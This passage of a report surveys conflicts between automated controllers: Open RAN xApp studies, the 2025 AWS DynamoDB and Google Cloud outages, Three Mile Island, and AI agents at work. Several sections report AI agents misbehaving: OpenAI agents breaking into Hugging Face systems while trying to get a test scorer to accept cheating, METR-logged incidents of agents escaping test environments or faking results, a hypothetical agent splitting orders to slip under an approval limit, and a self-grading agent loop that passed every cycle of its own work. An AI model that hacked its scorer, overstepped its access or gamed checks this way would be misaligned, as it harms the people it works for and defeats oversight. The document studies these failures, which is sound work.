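In *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) simulated an indirect conflict in a network with four radio units and 16 users. One xApp learned to set the power for each group of resource blocks, and another learned to assign the groups to users. Both were meant to maximise the total data sent. Each learned without the other running, while the resource the other would control was divided equally.

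When the two xApps ran together without coordination, performance fell in every scenario, by 5 per cent with light traffic and slow-moving users and by 16 per cent with heavy traffic and fast-moving ones. The power xApp could assign power to blocks that no user had, or the other xApp could give a user many blocks that received little power.

The researchers then trained a scheduler to decide, once per simulated second, which xApps should be active, based on the users' average speed and the traffic volume. When it could choose only between the two trained xApps, it did better than running both without coordination but worse than running either alone. The second result is surprising because the scheduler could have chosen to run only one. It probably did worse because an xApp's last settings stayed in force after the scheduler switched it off, and went out of date as the users moved.

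Performance was best when the scheduler could also choose two simple programs that divided power or blocks equally. When one of these replaced a trained xApp, that xApp's decisions were not used. The scheduler must also be trained, and an operator with a different goal or set of xApps would probably have to retrain it.

### Choosing a power level

A controller can also compromise between two requests. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated a cell in which an energy-saving program requests a transmit power of 0.01 watts and a coverage program requests about 40 watts. An arbiter chooses one of 21 levels from that range to maximise the network's total data rate minus a penalty for power. The operator decides how heavily to weight the penalty.

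The arbiter uses a digital twin, a simulation of the network that predicts the score for each level. The twin becomes unreliable if its power values for the neighbouring cells are wrong. The arbiter therefore compares the twin's predictions with the measured results. When the average error gets too large, the arbiter returns to the level with the best measured score so far.

The study had no run in which both programs' commands took effect without mitigation. It compared the arbiter with other ways of choosing a level, including always following the twin. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible score, scaled from 0 for the best available choice to 1 for the worst.

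| Method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Arbiter that checks the twin | 0.017 |
| Always grant the energy saver's request | 0.046 |
| Always choose the midpoint | 0.053 |
| Always follow the twin | 0.159 |
| Always grant the coverage program's request | 0.665 |

Following the twin gave the best possible score when the twin was accurate, but its average score over six levels of error was worse than that of always choosing the midpoint. With the largest error and a low energy penalty, following the twin produced a total data rate of about 53 megabits per second, compared with 64 for the arbiter.

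The arbiter was weak at meeting the two fixed service targets, a minimum data rate and a maximum power. It met an average of 74 per cent of them, whereas always granting the energy saver's request met both every time. The simulation also favoured the arbiter. The twin was accurate for the first ten steps, so the arbiter could record a good level before the errors began, and the best level didn't change afterwards. The researchers also used the same runs to choose the best error threshold and to produce the results.

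Some conflicts may not need intervention. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, simulated 13 base stations and 117 phones, with a coverage program that requested more power and an energy saver that requested less. For each conflict, their method predicts the weakest phone signal half a second later, with a margin of error of 3.36 dB based on past prediction errors. For example, if the two requests cancel out and the minimum acceptable signal is −95 dBm, the method allows both requests when the present signal is at least −91.64 dBm, and reduces or blocks the power cut when it is below −98.36 dBm. In between, it postpones the cut for up to two cycles to wait for new measurements.

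| Policy | Data rate (megabits per second) | Energy (joules) | Share of decisions with the signal below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 68.40 | 4,512.7 | 92.8% |
| Coverage program always wins | 76.80 | 4,425.6 | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.15 | 4,396.3 | 58.2% |

Triage had the best result on all three measures, but the weakest signal was still too low in more than half of the decisions. Triage also seldom let the energy saver's actions through unchanged. In one run with 400 conflicts, it let 19 through, postponed 101 and modified 280. The paper describes this as 30 per cent fewer interventions than always favouring the coverage program, but if postponements count as interventions, the reduction is less than 5 per cent.

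Rejecting every conflicting power cut used less energy than allowing them all, and the paper doesn't explain why. It is therefore unclear how much of the 2.6 per cent energy saving came from the triage method's choice of which cuts to allow.

### Why implicit conflicts are hardest to detect

An operator can find potential direct conflicts before running any xApps by comparing the parameters each one controls. To find indirect conflicts, the operator also needs to know which parameters affect which indicators. Implicit conflicts depend on links that may be missing from the operator's records.

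*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* describes a rule that can miss conflicts between xApps. When an indicator misses its target, the rule identifies the parameter that an xApp recently changed and checks whether the operator's table links the two. If the table doesn't link them, the rule reports an implicit conflict when the parameter is on a list of unassigned parameters, and no conflict otherwise. If the table lists transmit power only as a cause of energy use, the rule would report no conflict even if the energy saver's change to transmit power caused failed handovers.

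The same researchers trained machine-learning models that classified conflicts 3.2 times faster than the rule, with near-perfect accuracy. But the researchers had developed the rule to label conflicts, so a model trained on those labels can match the rule's output almost perfectly and still miss the same conflicts.

Another approach is to learn the missing links from data. *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (2026) divides this into learning how parameters and indicators interact, reconstructing the graph, and searching it for each type of conflict. Simple correlations can be misleading. If a wider bandwidth increases both the number of resource blocks and the download speed, the blocks may appear to affect speed more than they do. Sharma and colleagues use causal methods to correct for such influences, but only those that somebody has identified can be corrected for.

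Sharma and colleagues generated their data by setting four parameters at random in a simulation of one base station and one phone. Operators of live networks have much less freedom to experiment, and a cell can have more than 2,000 parameters. Testing xApps in advance also becomes impractical as their number grows. Twenty xApps form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and in the scheduler study, the same pair did three times as much damage in some conditions as in others.

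Many systems therefore wait until an indicator falls below a threshold, and by then the conflict has already caused damage, such as dropped calls. The triage method has the same limitation, because the coverage program requests more power only after the signal has become weak.

Making a detector less sensitive to random noise adds further delay. The arbiter with the digital twin averages its prediction errors, giving the newest one a weight of 0.3, and stops trusting the twin when the average reaches 1. If the error has a constant size *m*, the average after *t* steps is

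*m*(1 − 0.7ᵗ).

An error of 2 reaches the threshold after two steps, and an error of 1.1 after seven. An error of 0.9 never reaches it, however long it lasts. A lower threshold would catch smaller errors but cause more false alarms. In the load-balancing example, even a very low threshold on the two programs' own indicators would miss the conflict, because both indicators improve.

### How far the results apply to software agents

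The mobile-network studies suggest that programs that each work well alone can harm the service when they run together. The same should be true of software agents that share files, budgets or customers. The studies' percentages don't apply to those agents, because they depend on the radio settings and programs the researchers chose.

The closest experiment with agents is by Xia and colleagues, who connected ChatGPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 to a simulated network as xApps with conflicting targets. The agents could only submit numerical targets, and an arbiter called xTRUCE chose the settings, always keeping to its model of the physical limits and to the operator's rules. When xTRUCE couldn't meet every target, it put the operator's highest priorities first and reported to the agents which targets it had missed, by how much, and why.

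The agents corrected impossible targets within three rounds of this feedback. Targets went unmet in 24 to 29 per cent of rounds, compared with 79 to 99 per cent under the other methods tested. In separate tests over a real radio link, xTRUCE produced an action every 100 milliseconds, and each action satisfied its safety rules even when the proposals were badly wrong.

Some of this improvement can come from agents lowering their targets. Lowering an impossible target is sensible, but giving up a reachable one would also reduce the share of unmet targets. To tell these cases apart, the operator would have to compare the final targets with its original instructions.

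Conflicts are also easier to arbitrate when all targets are numerical. A controller can choose a power level between the two requested, but there may be no sensible midpoint between issuing a refund and refusing it. A support desk agent might also email a customer, edit a file or ask another agent to act, so nobody could list all the relevant parameters in advance.

Direct conflicts are the easiest to recognise in both settings because software can detect when two agents try to change the same record, but the method for settling them can affect the outcome. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) examined agents that could request the same position or object in a simulated space. The order in which the system carried out requests could change which agents got access and how much progress they made, even when the agents' intentions stayed the same. Rejecting every conflicting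 request removed this effect but could prevent useful work.

Rejecting an agent's work can also waste far more time than rejecting an xApp's command. The xApp can send a new command within seconds, but the agent may have spent an hour on its task. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that an agent that locks a file for the whole task blocks every other agent that needs it. If agents work without locks and the system checks for conflicts at the end, a single conflict can waste all of an agent's work. The paper also cites an audit of more than 200 records of multi-agent runs, which attributed over a third of failures to misalignment between agents. That category includes agents that used the same resource without knowing about each other, but it is broader than loop conflict.

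An agent may also look for a way around a rejection, whereas the losing xApp in the testbed with three phones just repeated its calculation every ten seconds. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical retailer where one agent tries to keep products in stock and another to limit the money tied up in inventory. The second agent delays orders, so the first marks them all as critical. The second then requires approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their own targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and its profits fall.

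The retailer example is invented, but the experiments on simulated regulations also produced plans that adapted an old trick to comply with a new rule. A check for orders above $10,000 would find nothing wrong at the retailer. Somebody would have to compare the total cost of the purchases with what the company used to pay.

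## Official incident reports from automated systems

An unplanned conflict between two copies of one program at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted cloud services in the Northern Virginia region from late on 19 October 2025 until the following afternoon. In the mobile-network experiments, researchers had chosen which programs would conflict. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence of events almost minute by minute, in Pacific time.

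### How an old plan emptied an address record

The trouble began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs reach it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB's name translates to the addresses of load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers. Load balancers constantly join and leave the service, so Amazon uses software to keep the DNS records current.

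One component, the DNS Planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan. The plan lists which load balancers should serve each endpoint (a name that customers connect to) and how much traffic each balancer should get. Three DNS Enactors apply the plans. They run independently in three availability zones (separate groups of data centres) so that updates continue if one Enactor fails. In control terms, a plan is a reference value, and an Enactor is a controller that makes the DNS records match it.

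An Enactor checks once that a plan is newer than the one in force, then applies it to the endpoints one by one. This is usually quick, so the check is still valid at the last endpoint. On 19 October, one Enactor had unusually long delays and had to keep retrying. The table shows what happened to the record for DynamoDB's main regional endpoint, with invented plan numbers.

| Delayed Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force at the endpoint |
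|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 101 is newer than plan 100 and starts work | Idle | 100 |
| Retries at other endpoints | Applies plan 140 to every endpoint | 140 |
| Reaches this endpoint and writes plan 101 | Starts to clean up old plans | 101 |
| Has finished with this endpoint | Deletes plan 101 because it is much older than plan 140 | None |

At 11:48 PM, the deletion removed every address for the endpoint, so programs could no longer find DynamoDB. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a later plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

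Plan 101 was a stale reference value, because it went out of date while its controller was still working towards it. That alone might have done little harm, since most load balancers in a slightly old plan would presumably still have been running, and the next plan would have replaced it. Deleting old plans was also sensible, since they are normally out of use. But the clean-up selected plans by age, and the delayed Enactor put an old plan back into use just as the fast one was deleting old plans. Together they left the endpoint with no addresses, although each Enactor had followed its rules.

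Every change to an endpoint was a transaction, so the endpoint always received one complete plan, but an old plan could still replace a newer one. The Enactors could have prevented this by comparing the plans' ages inside each transaction. Running a single Enactor would also have prevented it, but updates would then have stopped whenever that Enactor failed.

Engineers traced the failure to DNS by 12:38 AM, got some internal tools working by 1:15 and restored all the DNS records by 2:25. Customers could connect again by 2:40, as their computers discarded stored copies of the faulty record.

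### Health checks that removed healthy machines

The outage continued after the repair. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server. A program renews the leases every few minutes, and each renewal depends on DynamoDB. So many leases had expired overnight that when DynamoDB came back, attempts to establish new ones timed out before they finished, and the failures added more attempts to the queue.

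Suppose, with invented figures, that the program handles 1,000 attempts a minute and an attempt expires after five minutes. If 20,000 are waiting, 15,000 expire before their turn. If each expired attempt adds a new one to the back of the queue, and the program still works through the expired ones, the new attempts expire too. The queue then grows and no more servers get a lease. During the actual incident, Amazon's customers saw "insufficient capacity" errors because EC2 does not place new machines on a server without a lease, even if that server is idle. At 4:14 AM, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the machines that ran the program, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 AM, every server had a lease.

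New virtual machines could now start, but another program had a backlog of network settings to send them. From 5:30 AM, this delay caused connection errors on some Network Load Balancers, which customers use to distribute traffic among their servers. A health-check subsystem regularly tests the load balancers' nodes and removes any that fail. It put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so some tests failed even though the node and the servers behind it were healthy. The next test might succeed, so the subsystem repeatedly removed nodes and servers from the DNS records and then restored them.

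This switching increased the load on the health-check subsystem and slowed its tests. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which removed capacity in the affected zones from service. A customer with servers spread evenly over three zones might need 75 per cent of them to handle the morning's traffic. Losing one zone would leave 67 per cent, so some connections would fail even if every server worked.

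Failover protects customers when machines fail tests because they are broken. In this incident, many machines failed only because their network settings arrived late, and taking them out of service caused the capacity shortage that failover is supposed to prevent. Amazon's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. Engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36, and the healthy machines came back into service. AWS says this resolved the connection errors, but it dates the end of the disruption to 2:09 PM, when engineers switched failover back on about 20 minutes after EC2 recovered.

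Other automatic repairs also relied on a supply of new machines. From 7:04 AM, machines behind Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand, were terminated after health checks failed, while EC2 still had trouble supplying replacements. Redshift, a data-analysis service, replaces machines whose credentials have expired, but the new machines could not start, so some customers' databases were stuck partway through the replacement. Staff restored the last of these databases at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB had recovered.

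Amazon disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and promised to fix the race between Enactors and add protection against incorrect plans before restarting them. It also announced new tests of the lease program's recovery and a throttle that responds to queue length. It is limiting how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. The limit reduces the damage when health checks are wrong, but does not make them more accurate. In a real failure larger than the limit, some broken machines would stay in service.

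Amazon had introduced a similar limit eight years earlier, which AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes. An employee working on S3, Amazon's storage service, entered one input to a command incorrectly and removed more servers than intended. Amazon then changed that tool to remove capacity more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. It also began auditing its other operational tools for similar checks, but a limit in one tool does not restrict how much capacity a different program can remove.

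### Status pages that depended on the failed service

The S3 outage began at 9:37 AM Pacific time on 28 February 2017. Until 11:37, Amazon could not update the status of individual services on its public dashboard because the dashboard's administration console needed S3, so each entry stayed as it was before the failure. In the meantime, Amazon posted news on Twitter and in a banner on the dashboard. It later changed the console to run in several regions.

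Those entries could mislead customers without anyone making a false report. If entries had expired unless somebody renewed them, they would have gone blank, and customers could at least have seen that the page was out of date.

Google Cloud's status page also depended on the service it reported on. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's report on the outage of 12 June 2025. At about 10:45 AM Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields spread around the world within seconds and crashed the program that authorises requests. Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes, and within 40 they had switched off the faulty part of the program everywhere. Google did not post its first public notice until about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had taken down the status page's infrastructure.

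The announcement therefore came after the main repair, although one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost both the service and the monitoring that would have alerted them. Ventrata told its customers about a Google outage four minutes before it could post that Google had acknowledged one. Google has promised to keep its monitoring and communications running even when Google Cloud is down.

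A backup that takes over only when a component fails to respond does not help if the component responds with invalid data. During the 2025 outage, Amazon's Support Center moved to another region as designed. It could also bypass the subsystem that holds account data if that subsystem's responses failed. But the subsystem returned invalid data, and the Support Center blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases until 2:40 AM.

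### Three Mile Island and the London power failure

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed to release excess pressure, but then stuck open. Its lamp in the control room showed only that the command to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The plant had installed the lamp after a relief valve stuck open there a year earlier. The reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. In October 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that the operators had trusted the lamp and had not heeded other indications.

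Like the lamp, the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor vessel, misled the staff. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal operation. The staff instead used the pressurizer level as a proxy, assuming that a high level there meant that water covered the core. This worked until water began escaping through the valve, after which the pressurizer level stayed high while the vessel lost water.

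The operators had been trained to hold the pressurizer at a specified level. Fearing they would overfill it, they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They were acting as a control loop with a poor proxy, the pressurizer's level, and their corrections helped to uncover the core. The commission found that the core would not have been damaged if they had left the cooling alone, even with the valve open. Replacing the lamp with a true position indicator would have removed only one of the two false readings.

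More signals might not have helped either. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

At a Google data centre in London, an accurate sensor was in the wrong place. The site normally takes power through two feeds, A and B, and has diesel generators in case both fail. In October 2026, the circuit breaker on feed B was open for repairs. At 6:53 AM on 20 October, a fault in an underground cable outside the site cut off feed A. According to Google Cloud (2026), the controller that starts the generators measured voltage on the utility's side of the breakers. Feed B was still live there, so the controller detected a normal supply even though the open breaker kept that power from reaching the building.

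The standby controller ran the same logic and used the same sensors as the main one, so it made the same mistake. When staff tried to switch the supply remotely, the system blocked the command because of the same voltage reading. Batteries powered the site for a few minutes, and servers began to lose power at 7:00. Staff restored power from another connection at 7:54, but most customers' machines did not recover until about 1:08 PM.

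Unlike the lamp in Pennsylvania, the voltage sensor gave a state signal, but for the cable outside the breaker, when the controller needed to know whether power was reaching the servers. Google has since reconfigured the controllers to check the breaker's position as well as the voltage. A generator test on 14 October had found other faults but not this one, which matters only when a feed is live but its breaker is open. Google's automated monitoring of the services themselves did detect errors and unreachable machines, four minutes after the servers began to fail.

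### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An automated scorer was judging whether they had completed the test's tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days of work at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the findings that the agents spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheating as success. This supports treating the incident as reward hacking that spread beyond the test. But the conclusion about motive relies partly on the agents' own records, and noze reports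 that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were false.

### Missing rates and untested alternatives

AWS says that an Enactor typically finishes its work quickly, but doesn't say how many plans Enactors have applied or how often one ran late, so outsiders cannot calculate how reliable the design was. Even with those figures, one accident would give only a rough estimate. If the system had run for a year with one such collision, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate would be about 0.025 to 5.6 collisions a year, or one every 40 years to one every two months. The true uncertainty is greater, because the public learned about this system only after it failed.

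Harmless versions of the same sequence might never be reported publicly. If a delayed Enactor wrote an old plan when no clean-up was running, the next plan would probably correct the record before customers noticed.

Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident found an earlier near miss. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because the pressurizer's level was rising, but the incident had no serious consequences. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and closing a second valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. Because the two cases differed in both reactor power and the length of the leak, comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned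 in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power might well uncover the core, but neither the company nor the regulator told other plants what their operators should do.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island judged how likely the accident was by using a 1974 study that had estimated the probabilities of equipment failures and human errors. By those estimates, an accident like this one was to be expected within the 400 or more reactor-years that American plants had accumulated by then. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI agents. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These incidents show that the Hugging Face intrusion was not unique, but nobody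 can calculate a rate from them without a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones.

Claims about what would have prevented an accident also vary in strength. The commission's finding that more emergency cooling water would have kept the core covered concerns a known physical process. In the report that Ventrata reproduced, Google says its engineers would have caught the 2025 fault before release if they could have switched the new feature on gradually, starting with internal projects. That seems to assume that somebody would also have tried a policy with blank fields during the trial. Google had released the program region by region without exposing the fault, because no policy change triggered the faulty code.

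Amazon's account also cannot show whether people would have managed DynamoDB's addresses better than the Enactors did. People would have had to maintain hundreds of thousands of records, and in 2017 someone took down S3 by entering one input incorrectly.

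## Field observations of companies and deployed agents

In the spring of 2026, some employees at Amazon and Meta gave AI agents pointless tasks to raise their own rankings in internal tables of AI use. This caused no outages, and the public learned about it because employees talked to journalists.

### Rankings of AI use at Amazon and Meta

Amazon wants more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week. It also began to track on internal leaderboards how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) its employees used, according to The Decoder's *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Some employees gave agents needless work through MeshClaw, an Amazon tool for creating agents that sort email, use apps such as Slack or start code deployments.

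This padding did little for the official target, which counts people, so a developer who asks one question a week counts as much as one whose agents run all night. The pressure seems to have come from the rankings and from what employees thought their managers did with them. Amazon told staff that token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they worried managers were watching anyway, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. One employee told 404 Media they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. In Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, which seems to describe the same person, that criticism came in a performance review.

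Amazon closed one of the rankings, KiroRank, on 29 May, according to Fortune (2026). KiroRank scored employees on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's developer platform. The official announcement said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Senior Vice President Dave Treadwell asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" and said the dashboard had created extra costs, which gives their suspicion some support.

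Amazon also distanced itself from KiroRank, saying that a group of employees had built the dashboard and that it "was not a formal or approved tool", according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Amazon now measures "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This is closer to what Amazon wants, and running an agent all night without useful work to do shouldn't raise it. But somebody has to decide which code is useful, and if the measure counts deployments, an engineer could raise it by splitting one change into several.

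A Meta employee independently built a ranking of coworkers' AI token use and named it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). It covered more than 85,000 employees. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, which draws on The Information's original story, puts their total use at 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. Some left agents running for hours to raise their numbers. Others reportedly told agents to make meaningless code changes, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta's Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026). The ranking disappeared two days after The Information's story, and a Meta spokesperson said its creator had chosen to remove it.

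Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy token use in remarks to Forbes. Roytburg quotes him as saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". Even if that is accurate, other engineers wouldn't necessarily become more productive by using more tokens. An excellent engineer with a lot of work to delegate will use many tokens, but so will a mediocre one who leaves an agent running overnight.

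A ranking can also affect people who aren't trying to win. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they inflated their token use only because they didn't want managers to see them using too little.

These reports are good evidence that some people at several companies padded their numbers, but they don't establish how many did or how much of the 60 trillion tokens was waste. Most of the employees are anonymous. Much of the coverage also repeats the Financial Times or The Information, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence, although 404 Media did its own interviews.

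Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised Amazon's incentive but told Roytburg that most people won't try a new way of working without one. A company might therefore accept some waste from such a ranking for a few months to get its staff started. Amazon's announcement implies that this worked. A fair test would be whether employees kept using the tools for real work after the ranking closed.

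### A target of twice as many pull requests

Pull requests are closer to a measure of output than token counts, which measure input. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main version. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI, and named merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

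The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who produced none that month, rose by a factor of 2.31.

Comparing two dates can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the company. But developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after starting to the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the increase came gradually as they used it more.

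He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than about the size of the increase. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, so higher productivity may partly explain heavier AI use. Two stricter methods, which compared each developer only with people who hadn't started yet, gave average increases of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

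He and colleagues found little sign that developers were splitting single changes into several pull requests to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by only about 10 per cent when the target was announced, although it applied to every developer from that day.

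The number of lines is weak evidence of useful work, because an AI tool can write 61 lines as easily as 35. Bug fixes grew even faster than features, and He et al. couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They say their checks are evidence against gaming but don't show what the added code was worth.

The clearest problem was in code review, where the company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

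| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

If these shares apply to the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The company's chosen measure, the number of merged pull requests, does not distinguish between the two groups.

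Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. He et al. also describe the merge rate as essentially stable. The share of pull requests that weren't merged grew from 9 to 15 per cent, but AI-written ones were merged as often as others once the researchers controlled for author, month and size.

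All these signals depend on somebody noticing a fault. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, and the company was replacing its reviewers during the study. Developers undo a change only after they find something wrong with it, which is harder when fewer people have read the code. The researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. They reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but a gradual decline could have produced the same figures.

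A token ranking would also have measured the company's progress badly, even without anyone cheating. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold. Part of the increase probably reflects a switch from another tool, Cursor, whose costs the figures leave out, but token spending would still have greatly exaggerated the growth in output.

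This was one anonymous company, and its conditions for AI were unusually good, with unlimited token budgets and many new code repositories. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was only about 12 per cent and not statistically significant. He and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

### From lines of code to downloads

A merged pull request does not show that anyone uses the resulting software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several stages between writing code and reaching users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and used public records and internal Microsoft data to identify when each started using an AI tool. They matched each developer with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier.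 Using an earlier year reduced the risk that the comparison group was using AI without the researchers' knowledge.

The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
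| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company would report a gain of 180 per cent if it judged its AI tools by commits, but 30 per cent if it counted releases. This gap can arise without anyone gaming the metric, because AI made code easier to write and so weakened the relationship between the amount of code and the amount of finished software.

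Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and the gain depends on how easily one can substitute for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, if *X* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort and both start at 1, output is

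*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. Unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent, because human effort then limits output.

The researchers estimated the elasticity from the same falling multiples it is meant to explain, so the good fit doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, developers might be putting more changes into each release, in which case counting releases would understate the gain. Reviewers' workload doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, which is separate evidence that human effort can become a bottleneck.

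Demirer and colleagues also examined new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't risen on any of the four. A larger share of new apps now fails to attract even a modest audience.

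This last comparison is weaker than the one between developers, because it follows the stores over time without a group unaffected by AI. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also excludes software that companies sell to other businesses or use only internally, so its app-store results don't apply to the company with the pull-request target.

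### Agents that ran a website for six weeks

In the software studies, people or other programs could still compare the code with what happened to it later. Park and Choi describe a deployment in which agents both did the work and judged it. The agents ran a public website in an autonomous loop for 61 cycles over about six weeks. At the end of a cycle, the loop read its own transcript and accepted the cycle if it had produced a new way of analysing the situation. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Meanwhile, arrivals, sign-ups, payments and search engine presence stayed flat or at zero.

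The loop may have judged every cycle correctly under its own rule, since the rule required new analysis and the agents produced it. An independent evaluator using the same rule might have accepted the same 57 cycles, so the choice of analysis as a proxy was as much at fault as the self-assessment. The agents recognised that the site was making no progress, but the loop could count that recognition as more analysis.

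The operators then gave the job to a separate program that read the site's databases, code history and web traffic. It rejected a cycle if the outside signals were zero and the agents had no evidence of useful action, such as a code change or a live page. Each rejection went into a file that the agents had to read at the start of the next cycle. In the following cycles, the agents switched from writing analysis to releasing changes.

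The operators had changed both the rule and the evaluator, so it is unclear from this case which change made the difference. Park and Choi also don't report an increase in visitors afterwards. A code change can satisfy the new evaluator even if it attracts nobody, so the agents could have kept passing with features that no one used. New websites often struggle to find visitors anyway, and there was no similar site for comparison. Park and Choi present the case only as motivation for their controlled experiment with the sign-up page.

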